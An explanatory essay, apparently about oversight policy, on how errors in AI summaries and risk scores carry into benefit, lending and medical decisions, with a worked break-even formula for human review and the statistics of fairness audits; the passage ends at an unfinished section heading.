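# How AI errors carry over into consequential decisions, and what human review and audits can guarantee

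## How an AI system's error becomes part of a decision

Hospitals, employers, banks, benefits agencies, courts and armed forces use AI systems to make, recommend or prepare decisions about people. A *consequential decision* is one that materially affects a person's health, liberty, income, work, family or safety, such as a diagnosis, a loan refusal or the removal of a child from a home. Some systems compute a score, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Others use large language models, which generate text, to summarize a case file, draft a letter or propose an outcome. All these systems make mistakes, as did the people who previously did the same work.

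Usually a person, the *reviewer*, sees the AI system's output and can accept, change or reject it before the decision takes effect. An *inherited error* is an error that begins in the output and remains in the final decision. The organisation that builds the system, the *provider*, and the organisation that uses it to make decisions, the *deployer*, share the work of preventing inherited errors.

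### One claim, from file to appeal

In an invented case, Dana, a warehouse packer with rheumatoid arthritis, applies for a disability benefit. She qualifies if she cannot use her hands reliably on most days. Her sixty-page file contains the claim form, her doctor's notes, employment records and a letter from her rheumatologist. The rheumatologist writes, in one sentence of the letter, that Dana cannot grip a cup on four or five days a week.

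The agency runs two models on the file. A language model condenses the sixty pages into half a page and leaves out the sentence about the cup. A second model computes a risk score, meant to reflect how likely the claim is to be incorrect. Nobody knows which past claims were incorrect, so the provider trained the model on a *proxy target*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the decision is about. Here, the proxy target is whether investigators later recovered money from the claimant. Dana has moved house twice in a year, which was common among the people who had to pay money back, and her score is high.

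The caseworker's screen shows the half-page summary, the score and a suggestion to refuse because the limitation has not been shown. She has forty files to close that day. Nothing in the summary meets the rule, so she approves the refusal, which is the right decision on the evidence in front of her. A letter goes out, and Dana has a month to appeal.

| Step | How an error can enter | What could stop it |
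|---|---|---|
| Data | A doctor's note contains a finding that nobody made | Dana checks her file before the agency uses it |
| Summary | The model drops, alters or invents a fact | The caseworker opens the rheumatologist's letter |
| Risk score | The proxy target picks up house moves instead of incorrect claims | The agency fully investigates a random sample of claims and compares the results with the scores |
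| Caseworker | She approves a wrong suggestion or overrides a right one | A colleague decides some of the same files without seeing the AI output |
| Letter | The reasons are too vague to contest | The letter lists the evidence behind the refusal, so Dana can spot the gap |
| Appeal | Dana never appeals, or the appeals officer works from the same summary | The officer goes back to the original documents |

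### Adoption, steering and storage

An error in an AI system's output can become part of a decision in three ways. In the first, *adoption*, the output becomes the decision. A fully automated system works this way by design. If a person reviews the outputs, adoption happens when she approves a wrong one. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that reviewers also make the opposite mistake, overriding accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Describing a reviewer therefore requires both the *catch rate*, which is the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and the *false override rate*, which is the share of right outputs she wrongly changes.

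In *steering*, the output shapes what the human looks at. A person given a ranking, a triage queue or a summary is still free to judge, but only on a selection. For example, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model to pick out claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Four weeks earlier, in a written answer of 22 October 2026 in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department had said that it does not use AI or machine-learning models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The two statements are compatible. But if the model passes over an incorrect claim, there may be no caseworker looking at it to notice the error. And a claimant whom the model picks out by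 mistake has to go through a review, even if the caseworker finds nothing wrong.

Summaries also influence decisions through smaller details, such as wording and omissions. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, which discusses how AI intake systems fail, gives the example of a patient who says "I think this is anxiety" and a summary that reads "Symptoms caused by anxiety", which turns the patient's guess into a stated cause. Omissions are common too. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a tool for finding them, and two board-certified clinicians each reviewed its top ten candidates for each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. In 24 of the 25, both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission. What a summary may leave out is partly a matter of judgement, since at least one clinician accepted 141 of the 250 candidates but both accepted only 71.

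*Storage* is the slowest route. An output or a decision goes into a record, and later decision-makers treat it as fact. Suppose Dana does not appeal. A year later, she applies for housing support, and the clerk finds her disability recorded as not established. If the agency trains its next model on closed claims, the training data will include her case as an example of a correct refusal.

Her doctor's notes may have had a similar history before they reached the agency. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, products that turn a consultation into a draft clinical note. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% had at least one error that a panel of AI models confirmed after being told to try to refute it. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none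 could have taken place. In one call the clinician explained that an examination was impossible, but the note still had an examination section describing the rash. Someone reading that note two years later would think the clinician had seen the rash. These telephone examinations are errors by any standard, but the 31.3% rate depends heavily on how strict the checkers are. On a sample of the same candidate errors, the checking model confirmed 9.3% under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones.

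### Why an omission is harder to notice than a false statement

Omissions in a summary are harder to find than false statements, because a reader can check a false statement against the file, the patient or general knowledge, but an omission leaves nothing to check. To find one, the reader has to list what the source contains, or ought to contain, and look for each item in the summary. That takes roughly as long as reading the source, which the summary was supposed to spare the reader.

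Automated checkers detect added or altered facts better than omissions. Deployers often use a second language model (an LLM judge) to compare a note with its transcript and flag problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on repaired clinical notes and copies with a single fact removed, added or altered. It measured how often the judges scored the damaged copy below the repaired note, which random guessing would do at a rate of 0.5. The judges' rates were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

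The gap also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), two fairly small models that reviewed draft answer keys caught 71% and 86% of the planted wrong entries, but restored only 10% and 15% of the right entries that the researchers had deleted. A larger model restored 37.5%, but it also made more than five unwarranted additions to each correct key.

In the clinical study, detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The more sensitive of two versions flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, still missing almost two thirds of them, and raised false alarms on 6.2% of intact notes.

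It is less clear whether human readers find omissions harder to catch than other errors. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, argues that omissions may be particularly difficult because the reader has to recognise what is absent. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, and they suspect that the asymmetry is specific to machine judges. For Dana's caseworker, access probably matters more than psychology. She has only the half page on her screen, so she cannot tell that a sentence is missing, however alert she is.

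### Where people can stand in the process

Under *full automation*, the system's output takes effect without anyone reviewing it first. Under *recommendation with human approval*, as in Dana's case, a reviewer signs off on each decision. This can work well. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But review takes time. In one simulation, editing each AI-drafted note took a mean of 4.5 minutes.

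In *monitoring with power to intervene*, the system acts by default, and a person watches its outputs and stops or corrects some of them. For example, a supervisor might freeze a suspicious payment in an automated run. *Appeal* comes after the decision and helps only people who know that something went wrong and have the energy to contest it.

An *audit* is a structured examination of a system or its use against stated criteria, by the organisation itself or by outsiders. Before deployment, an auditor could run Dana's summariser on a thousand old files and count the facts it drops. This might stop the organisation from deploying a bad system, but it can't show how caseworkers will use the summariser, because none of them have used it yet. After deployment, the auditor can compare the decisions on closed claims with the original documents. This tests the caseworkers and the software together,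 but by then some claimants will already have received refusals.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts oversight into layers. Real-time oversight acts on single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects one AI-written report. Systemic oversight works over longer periods, often on aggregate data, and leads to changes in the system or the workflow. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A deployer needs more than the real-time layer because some errors are visible only across many cases. A caseworker who handles forty files a day cannot tell that the risk model gives too high a score to everyone who has recently moved house.

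It is hard to tell from an arrangement's name whether it works. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention) and fitting intentions. Dana's caseworker has the power, since she can reject the suggestion, but she lacks the knowledge because the decisive sentence is not on her screen. She may no longer be paying close attention by the fortieth file, and if the agency rates her on how many files she closes, that incentive may conflict with the intentions she needs.

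### Two standards of success

Whether human review works depends on the standard of comparison. One standard is that the human and the AI together decide better than the AI alone, which means the reviewer improves the decisions. The other is that they decide no worse than the human alone, which means adding the AI has not made decisions worse.

An AI system can improve on caseworkers' decisions even when human review makes the system's own decisions worse, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose that caseworkers alone get 12 claims in 100 wrong, the system alone gets 8 wrong, and the two together get 10 wrong. Decisions have improved since the agency bought the system, but they would improve further if the reviewer stopped intervening. Now suppose that caseworkers alone get 6 wrong, the system alone gets 15 wrong, and the two together get 9 wrong. Review reduces the system's errors from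 15 to 9, but claimants were better off when caseworkers decided alone. Which outcome an agency gets depends on the AI's error rate, the catch rate and the false override rate.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding levels of oversight. The first is *handover*, where a human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is *error detection*. The third is *synergy*, where people step in on wrong outputs and rely on right ones well enough that the human and the system together outperform either alone. A pair that achieves synergy meets both standards. However, the counts alone treat all errors alike, and a wrongful refusal is much worse for Dana than a wrongful payment is for the agency.

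### What the law requires as of December 2026

Sterz and colleagues cite Ben Green's survey of 41 policy documents, which found that some restrict decisions made solely by machine, while others, such as Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, stress human discretion. New York City instead requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, consent, and decisions that legislation authorises with safeguards. The rule's weakness is the word "solely". Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the required degree of human involvement remains unclear, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human really made the decision.

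The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a loan decision counts as automated if it rested decisively on the automated score, even if the responsible person had real power to decide otherwise. On that reading, if Dana's agency follows the suggested outcome nearly every time, she can argue that the decision was automated even though a person signed it.

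The EU's AI Act sets stronger written requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include certain uses that govern access to essential public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

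None of this binds Dana's agency yet. The European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the dates as postponed by an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready, and by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only gained time.

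Even once the duties apply, the one on automation bias will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act places this awareness duty on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, while many causes of the bias, such as workload, training and accountability, lie with the deployer. They argue that deployers should share the duty, and that a provider should not be able to meet it just by notifying reviewers that automation bias exists.

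A single decision rarely shows bias. Psychologists establish bias through experiments with many observations, and re-running an agency's review process as an experiment after a complaint would usually cost too much. That leaves expert testimony about working conditions, such as what reviewers knew about the system and how long they kept each file open. A log showing three minutes per file would help show how the caseworker was working that day, but it would not prove why she refused Dana.

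Proving bias also requires a correct answer to compare the decision with, and the parties often dispute what that answer is. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers selection fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so by the provider's measure the output is unfair and the reviewer should have stepped in. The deployer may consider the process that selected the same seven people fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on statistics and does not oblige a court to adopt the provider's threshold.

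## Reasoning about human review: when a reviewer lowers the error rate

Dana's caseworker removes some of the system's errors but adds others by changing correct outputs. A short calculation shows when she removes more errors than she adds.

### The break-even condition

Take a decision with two possible outcomes, such as paying or refusing a benefit. Let e be the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and o the false override rate. A final decision can be wrong because the output was wrong and the reviewer let it through, which happens in a share e(1 − c) of all cases. It can also be wrong because the output was right and she changed it, which happens in a share (1 − e)o. The final error rate is the sum:

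e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Without review, the error rate would be e. Review therefore helps only if the errors she removes, ec, outnumber the errors she adds, (1 − e)o. Dividing both by eo gives the condition:

c/o > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the odds that an output is correct. If the system is correct nine times in ten, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one.

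Suppose e is 10%, c is 40% and o is 5%. Out of 1,000 claims, the system gets 100 wrong, and the reviewer corrects 40 and misses 60. She also changes 45 of the 900 right outputs to wrong ones. The agency ends up with 105 wrong decisions, or 10.5%, which is slightly worse than with no review. At this e, review lowers the error rate only if the ratio of c to o is more than 9, and hers is 8.

The same condition, stated without the three rates, is that more than half of the reviewer's changes must be corrections. Here only 40 of the 85 changes were corrections. An agency can check this by re-examining a sample of the cases its reviewers changed.

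A more accurate system is much harder to improve by review. At an error rate of 1%, right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so review lowers the error rate only if c is more than 99 times o. Even a reviewer who caught every wrong output would raise the error rate if she changed more than about 1% of the right ones.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Ratio c/o | Ratio must exceed | Final error rate |
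|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 8 | 9 | 10.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 9 | 8.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 20 | 9 | 7.8% |
| 1% | 40% | 5% | 8 | 99 | 5.55% |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 50 | 99 | 1.98% |

With a very bad system, almost any review helps. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. At that rate, a reviewer who cancelled accusations by tossing a coin would have reduced the share of wrong decisions to 50%. Where a human reviewer did take part, 44% of the fraud allegations were still wrong.

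### Unequal costs and changing rates

The condition above treats all errors as equally harmful. If some are worse than others, we multiply the right-hand side by the average harm of the errors the reviewer adds, divided by the average harm of the errors she removes.

Suppose a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment. If the reviewer in the example corrects 40 wrongful refusals and adds 45 wrongful payments, she removes 200 units of harm and adds 45, and the ratio she needs falls from 9 to 1.8. If she instead corrects 40 wrongful payments and adds 45 wrongful refusals, she removes 40 units and adds 225, and the ratio she needs rises to 45. An agency can use this when deciding what to review. If caseworkers see only the suggested refusals, any error they add is a wrongful payment, the less harmful kind.

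The formula also assumes that e, c and o are fixed, but they can differ between groups of cases. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 claims are complicated and contain 60 of the system's 100 errors. On those 200, the same reviewer corrects 24 errors and adds 7. On the 800 simple claims, she corrects 16 and adds 38. If the agency sends her only the complicated claims, the final error rate is 8.3% instead of 10.5%, and she has less work. To do this, the agency needs some way to recognise the complicated claims in advance.

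An agency also can't easily raise c without raising o. If a manager tells reviewers to be more sceptical, they will probably make more corrections and more false overrides, just as a skin-cancer test that flags more lesions usually flags more harmless ones.

### Adding a second checker

Suppose an agency adds a second checker, either another person or another model, and each checker errs on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the second is wrong on 10% of the first one's mistakes, so both are wrong on 1% of all cases. If the second is instead wrong on half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong on 5% of all cases, even though each checker is as accurate as before. The difference comes from *shared errors*, mistakes that two systems, or a system and its checker, make on the same cases.

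Shared errors also make agreement misleading. Out of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the independent checkers agree on 820 and are wrong in 10 of those, while the checkers with shared errors agree on 900 and are wrong in 50. An agency that judged quality by agreement rate would prefer the worse arrangement.

Someone also has to settle the cases where the checkers disagree. If the second checker has the final say, the error rate is 10% in both arrangements, because that is the second checker's own error rate. The agency gains only if someone more reliable settles the disputed cases. Two people who read Dana's half-page summary will share the error it contains. The agency has to measure how often two AI models err on the same cases.

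Engineers faced the same problem long before AI. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, even though the plant had at least two of every safety system. Backup cooling started automatically when the main water supply failed, but a relief valve had stuck open and was draining water. The pipes that should have brought more water were useless because workers had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position.

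### Bainbridge: automation removes the practice that monitoring needs

So far c and o have been properties of the reviewer. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a job makes both worse. The paper is about operators who monitor automated industrial plants and aircraft and take over when something goes wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be inexperienced. Operators also have to take over when the process is misbehaving and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by controlling it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

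Attention is limited too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for only about half an hour to a source where little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an alert and practised operator faces a further difficulty. The owner installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The formula shows when that is true. Suppose a reviewer decides every case afresh, is wrong in a share h of cases whatever the system's output, and always imposes her own answer. Then c is 1 − h, o is h, and the final error rate is h. She improves on the system only if she is more accurate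 than it is. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but only by intervening selectively, when she has a particular reason to think the output is wrong.

Bainbridge's argument about speed matters less for benefit claims than for reactors, because a caseworker has time to read the rheumatologist's letter. The argument about practice applies more directly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when the lawyer loses the feel for a strategic omission. If lost practice lowers a reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 40%, and the other rates in the first example stay the same, the final error rate rises from 8.5% to 10.5%. Review that lowered the error rate when the agency introduced it now raises it, although the system has not changed.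 Measuring how fast such skills fade in real workplaces requires field studies.

Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Bainbridge also warns against increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting the computer. A *seeded error test* measures a reviewer's catch rate by placing cases with known wrong AI outputs among their work. It carries the same risk, and o rises if reviewers respond by distrusting everything.

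### Green: oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents with rules on government algorithms and concludes that most research shows people failing at the oversight these policies expect of them. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who used a child-welfare screening tool overrode many of its errors. Green's larger complaint is political, and better training would not resolve it. Because lawmakers assume that review works, they allow agencies to use systems that would otherwise look too unreliable or unjust. Agency leaders can then praise the system for its successes and blame frontline workers for its failures.

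Green especially criticizes treating overrides as proof of quality. European and British data protection guidance warns that if reviewers agree with a system too often, regulators should regard its decisions as solely automated. Suppose a regulator expected reviewers to change 5% of outputs. If the system is wrong in only 1% of cases, at least four of every five changes must be mistakes, and the final error rate can't be below 4%.

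Green finds the same confusion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that never changes a sentence is pointless, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

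In place of these rules Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which puts the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts a system. The agency would write a public report answering two questions:

- **Does an algorithm belong in this decision at all?** Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An untrustworthy algorithm has no place in a decision that needs a lot of discretion.
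- **Can people actually oversee it?** The agency would run experiments, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will use the system, and keep monitoring after adoption.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

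One objection is that the agency's unaided staff may be making worse decisions while it gathers this evidence. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms, so it is not committed to the status quo. Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would not justify a system that violates rights, and might make such a system harder to oppose. This second argument matters for police surveillance, where people dispute the purpose. Few people dispute that a benefits agency should pay those who qualify, so the case for or against review there depends mainly on the measured values of e, c and o.

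### Elish: the reviewer as a moral crumple zone

A reviewer who signs decisions is easy to blame for them, even if she cannot improve them. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming this person protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed, bought or maintained it.

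Early headlines blamed human error for the accident at Three Mile Island. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off backup pumps, but they had no direct gauge of the cooling water and relied on a misleading reading instead. Elish finds a more formal version of this problem in aviation. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Under US certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

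Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Elish's cases are a handful of famous accidents, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The analysis also concerns public perceptions more than legal liability.

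The prospect of blame can also change how people review. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means extra paperwork and, if the tool is right, harm to the patient and liability for a delayed diagnosis. The doctor therefore has a personal reason to accept the output, whatever is best for the patient. Fewer overrides of this kind lower o, but they also lower c.

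### What a reviewer can add

Defenders of human review reply first that reviewers have information the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues, who agree that humans in the loop often fail, imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions has good reason to question the estimate, even if the software is generally better at estimating risk. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can be useful if she intervenes selectively in this way. If she overrides only because of such facts, o can be close to zero.

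*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to the tradition that Bainbridge helped to found, makes the related point that designers tend to treat human variability as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. But every case is different in some way, and, as Crootof and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer who makes an exception each time gives up the consistency that the system offered. The information also has to reach the reviewer, which it did not in Dana's case.

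A second reply is that accuracy is only one aim. Correcting errors is one of nine roles that Crootof and colleagues identify for a human in the loop. A person may also act as a backstop when the system breaks down, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, or slow the process down. A regulator might knowingly accept a few more errors to achieve these aims. Patients also appear to value a human presence. In a study reported in Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now*, having a clinician in the loop increased the likelihood that patients would choose a visit by 18.4%. But Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there only to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. And a reviewer who explains an output she does not understand is rationalising it after the fact.

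The third reply, which answers Elish most directly, is that the affected person needs someone answerable for the decision. Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold a reviewer responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Sterz and colleagues require something similar of an effective overseer. A reviewer without these is what Elish calls a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for errors she had little power to prevent.

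These replies are good reasons to have a person somewhere in the process, but not always to have one approve every output. Dana needs somebody who will explain the refusal, listen to her and reopen the file. An appeals officer with the original documents could do that better than a caseworker with forty files to close.

### Price: medical AI that does not depend on a clinician

Nicholson Price, a law professor and co-author of *Humans in the Loop*, takes this separation of tasks furthest. Price's *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) argues that regulators leave much of the work of governing medical AI to individual clinicians, many of whom lack the time or training to check outputs. Often no suitable clinician is available. Price's *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* (2024) points to a system that screens for diabetic eye disease, a job that used to require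 an ophthalmologist. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price said such a tool loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to double-check its answers. Some systems should therefore be designed to work almost regardless of who the human is or how that person was trained.

Where clinicians do stay involved, Price wants hospitals to specify the clinicians' role. Explaining results kindly to a patient is a different task from verifying them. Hospitals should also monitor how well the clinician and the AI perform together.

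According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and medical organisations, in the longer term, to test systems with minimal clinician oversight. After release, experts would check random samples of cases for problems that Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, says regular reporting does not cover, such as worse performance on particular groups of patients.

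The break-even condition supports this proposal for very accurate systems, since few reviewers could be 99 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. But experts who spot-check a random 2% of cases can correct only about 2% of the errors directly, and the other patients benefit only if the hospital repairs or withdraws the system in response. An occasional check also wouldn't help a patient whose refusal of transfusions is not in the system's data.

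The proposal also depends on knowing e in the place where the system is used. Price cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that performed well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had picked up features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Each hospital would therefore need to test a system on its own patients, and many small ones lack the staff and money to do so. Price recommends that policymakers, non-governmental organisations and academic medical centres develop standards that poorer hospitals can use too.

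## Reasoning about audits: what a test of the system can prove

Price's proposal and the break-even condition both depend on e, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. An auditor can estimate e by running the system on cases with known answers and counting the errors. Such a test proves less than it may seem to, even when the provider is honest.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an auditor draws 300 random cases from an agency's files and the system gets every one right. Its true error rate could still be above zero. A system that errs on 1% of cases has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give a general formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. After n cases without a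 failure, the highest failure rate compatible with the result, at a confidence level of 1 − α, is:

1 − α^(1/n)

If an audit finds no errors in 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.99% at 95% confidence (α = 0.05). If the agency makes 200,000 decisions a year, that still allows about 2,000 errors. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or 200 errors a year, would take almost 3,000 cases without an error.

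The same sample shows almost nothing about small groups. People who make up 1% of claimants supply about three of the 300 cases, and if all three are clean, the auditor can rule out only error rates above 63% for that group. If the system got 30% of the group's claims wrong, the auditor would still see three clean cases about a third of the time. The auditor would do better to draw 300 cases from the group itself, provided the agency knows who belongs to it.

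In very small groups, no result can be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how uneven the outcomes must be before a test at the usual 5% level detects discrimination. If a system refuses half of all applicants, the test detects discrimination against a group of ten only if the system refuses at least nine of them. In a group of four, even refusing all four would not be enough, because that would happen by chance one time in sixteen.

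### Comparing two groups

A fairness audit usually compares error rates between groups, which takes far more cases. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how to work out the number. Suppose the system errs on 10% of one group's cases and 12% of another's. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With equal samples, the number of cases needed from each group is:

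(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,840

The chosen false alarm risk and power determine the first bracket. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences take many cases to detect, while telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200 cases per group.

The total number of cases can therefore be misleading, and *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) sets a minimum for each group instead. A group that makes up 1% of claimants receives only 2,000 of the agency's 200,000 decisions a year, so collecting 3,840 cases would take almost two years. If the small group has the 12% error rate, comparing it with a very large sample of everyone else reduces the number to about 2,100, which is still slightly more than the group receives in a year.

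Some comparisons need even more data. An auditor comparing how often the system misses qualified people in each group can use only the people who qualify. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many cases for this kind of comparison as for comparing how often each group received a positive prediction.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) list three possible explanations for a clean fairness result: there may be no disparity, the auditor may have looked at the wrong features, or the group may have been too small. The printed output looks the same in all three cases. They demonstrated the problem of wrong features on synthetic patient data, where they knew what caused each disparity. Their diagnostic tool identified the cause correctly in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong columns, it found the cause in none of 48 cases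 and gave no warning. The synthetic data cannot show how often this happens in hospitals.

An audit's result depends heavily on which side has to prove its case. An external auditor usually starts from the assumption that the system is fair and looks for evidence against it, so a sample too small to find anything benefits the provider. Singh and colleagues note that an internal audit might reverse the test and require the company to show that the system is fair. A small sample then counts against the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it.

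Verdicts near the pass mark can also change when an audit is rerun on the same model under different numerical settings. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits this way. Of the 17 verdicts where the margin of error included the pass mark, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. An audit report that gives only "pass" or "fail" doesn't show which of these groups a verdict belongs to.

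### Outcomes that nobody observes

So far the auditor has been able to find out the right answer in each case, but a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. Those 35 approvals were mistakes. But of the 300 people it refused, anywhere from none to all might have repaid, so the overall error rate could be from 3.5% to 33.5%. Collecting more applications of the same kind would not narrow this range.

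Statisticians call it the problem of *selective labels* when outcomes are known only for people who received a particular decision. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a fairness measure based on accepted people ignores any disparity among those who were rejected. If a lender wrongly refuses many reliable applicants from one district, but the few it accepts from there repay as well as everyone else, an audit of repayments would find nothing wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem with bail, where no one can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. It also cites research showing that tests on approved loan applicants misrepresent a system's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

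In some settings, someone can find the missing answer after the refusal. A doctor can investigate whether Dana can grip a cup on most days, so her agency can measure its wrongful refusals by thoroughly investigating a random sample of refused claims. Nobody can look up whether a refused borrower would have repaid. To measure its wrongful refusals directly, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of people it would normally turn down, and accept the losses.

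A cheaper option is to train a second model to predict the missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* does. But a model trained on accepted applicants may make wrong predictions about rejected ones if the lender turned them down for reasons that are not in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) instead examines what can be established about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness from the observed outcomes alone.

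A flawed system can also pass an audit if the auditor treats a proxy as the right answer. For example, a health-risk score that predicts patients' costs instead of their needs could pass if the auditor checks it against recorded costs.

### When something changes after the audit

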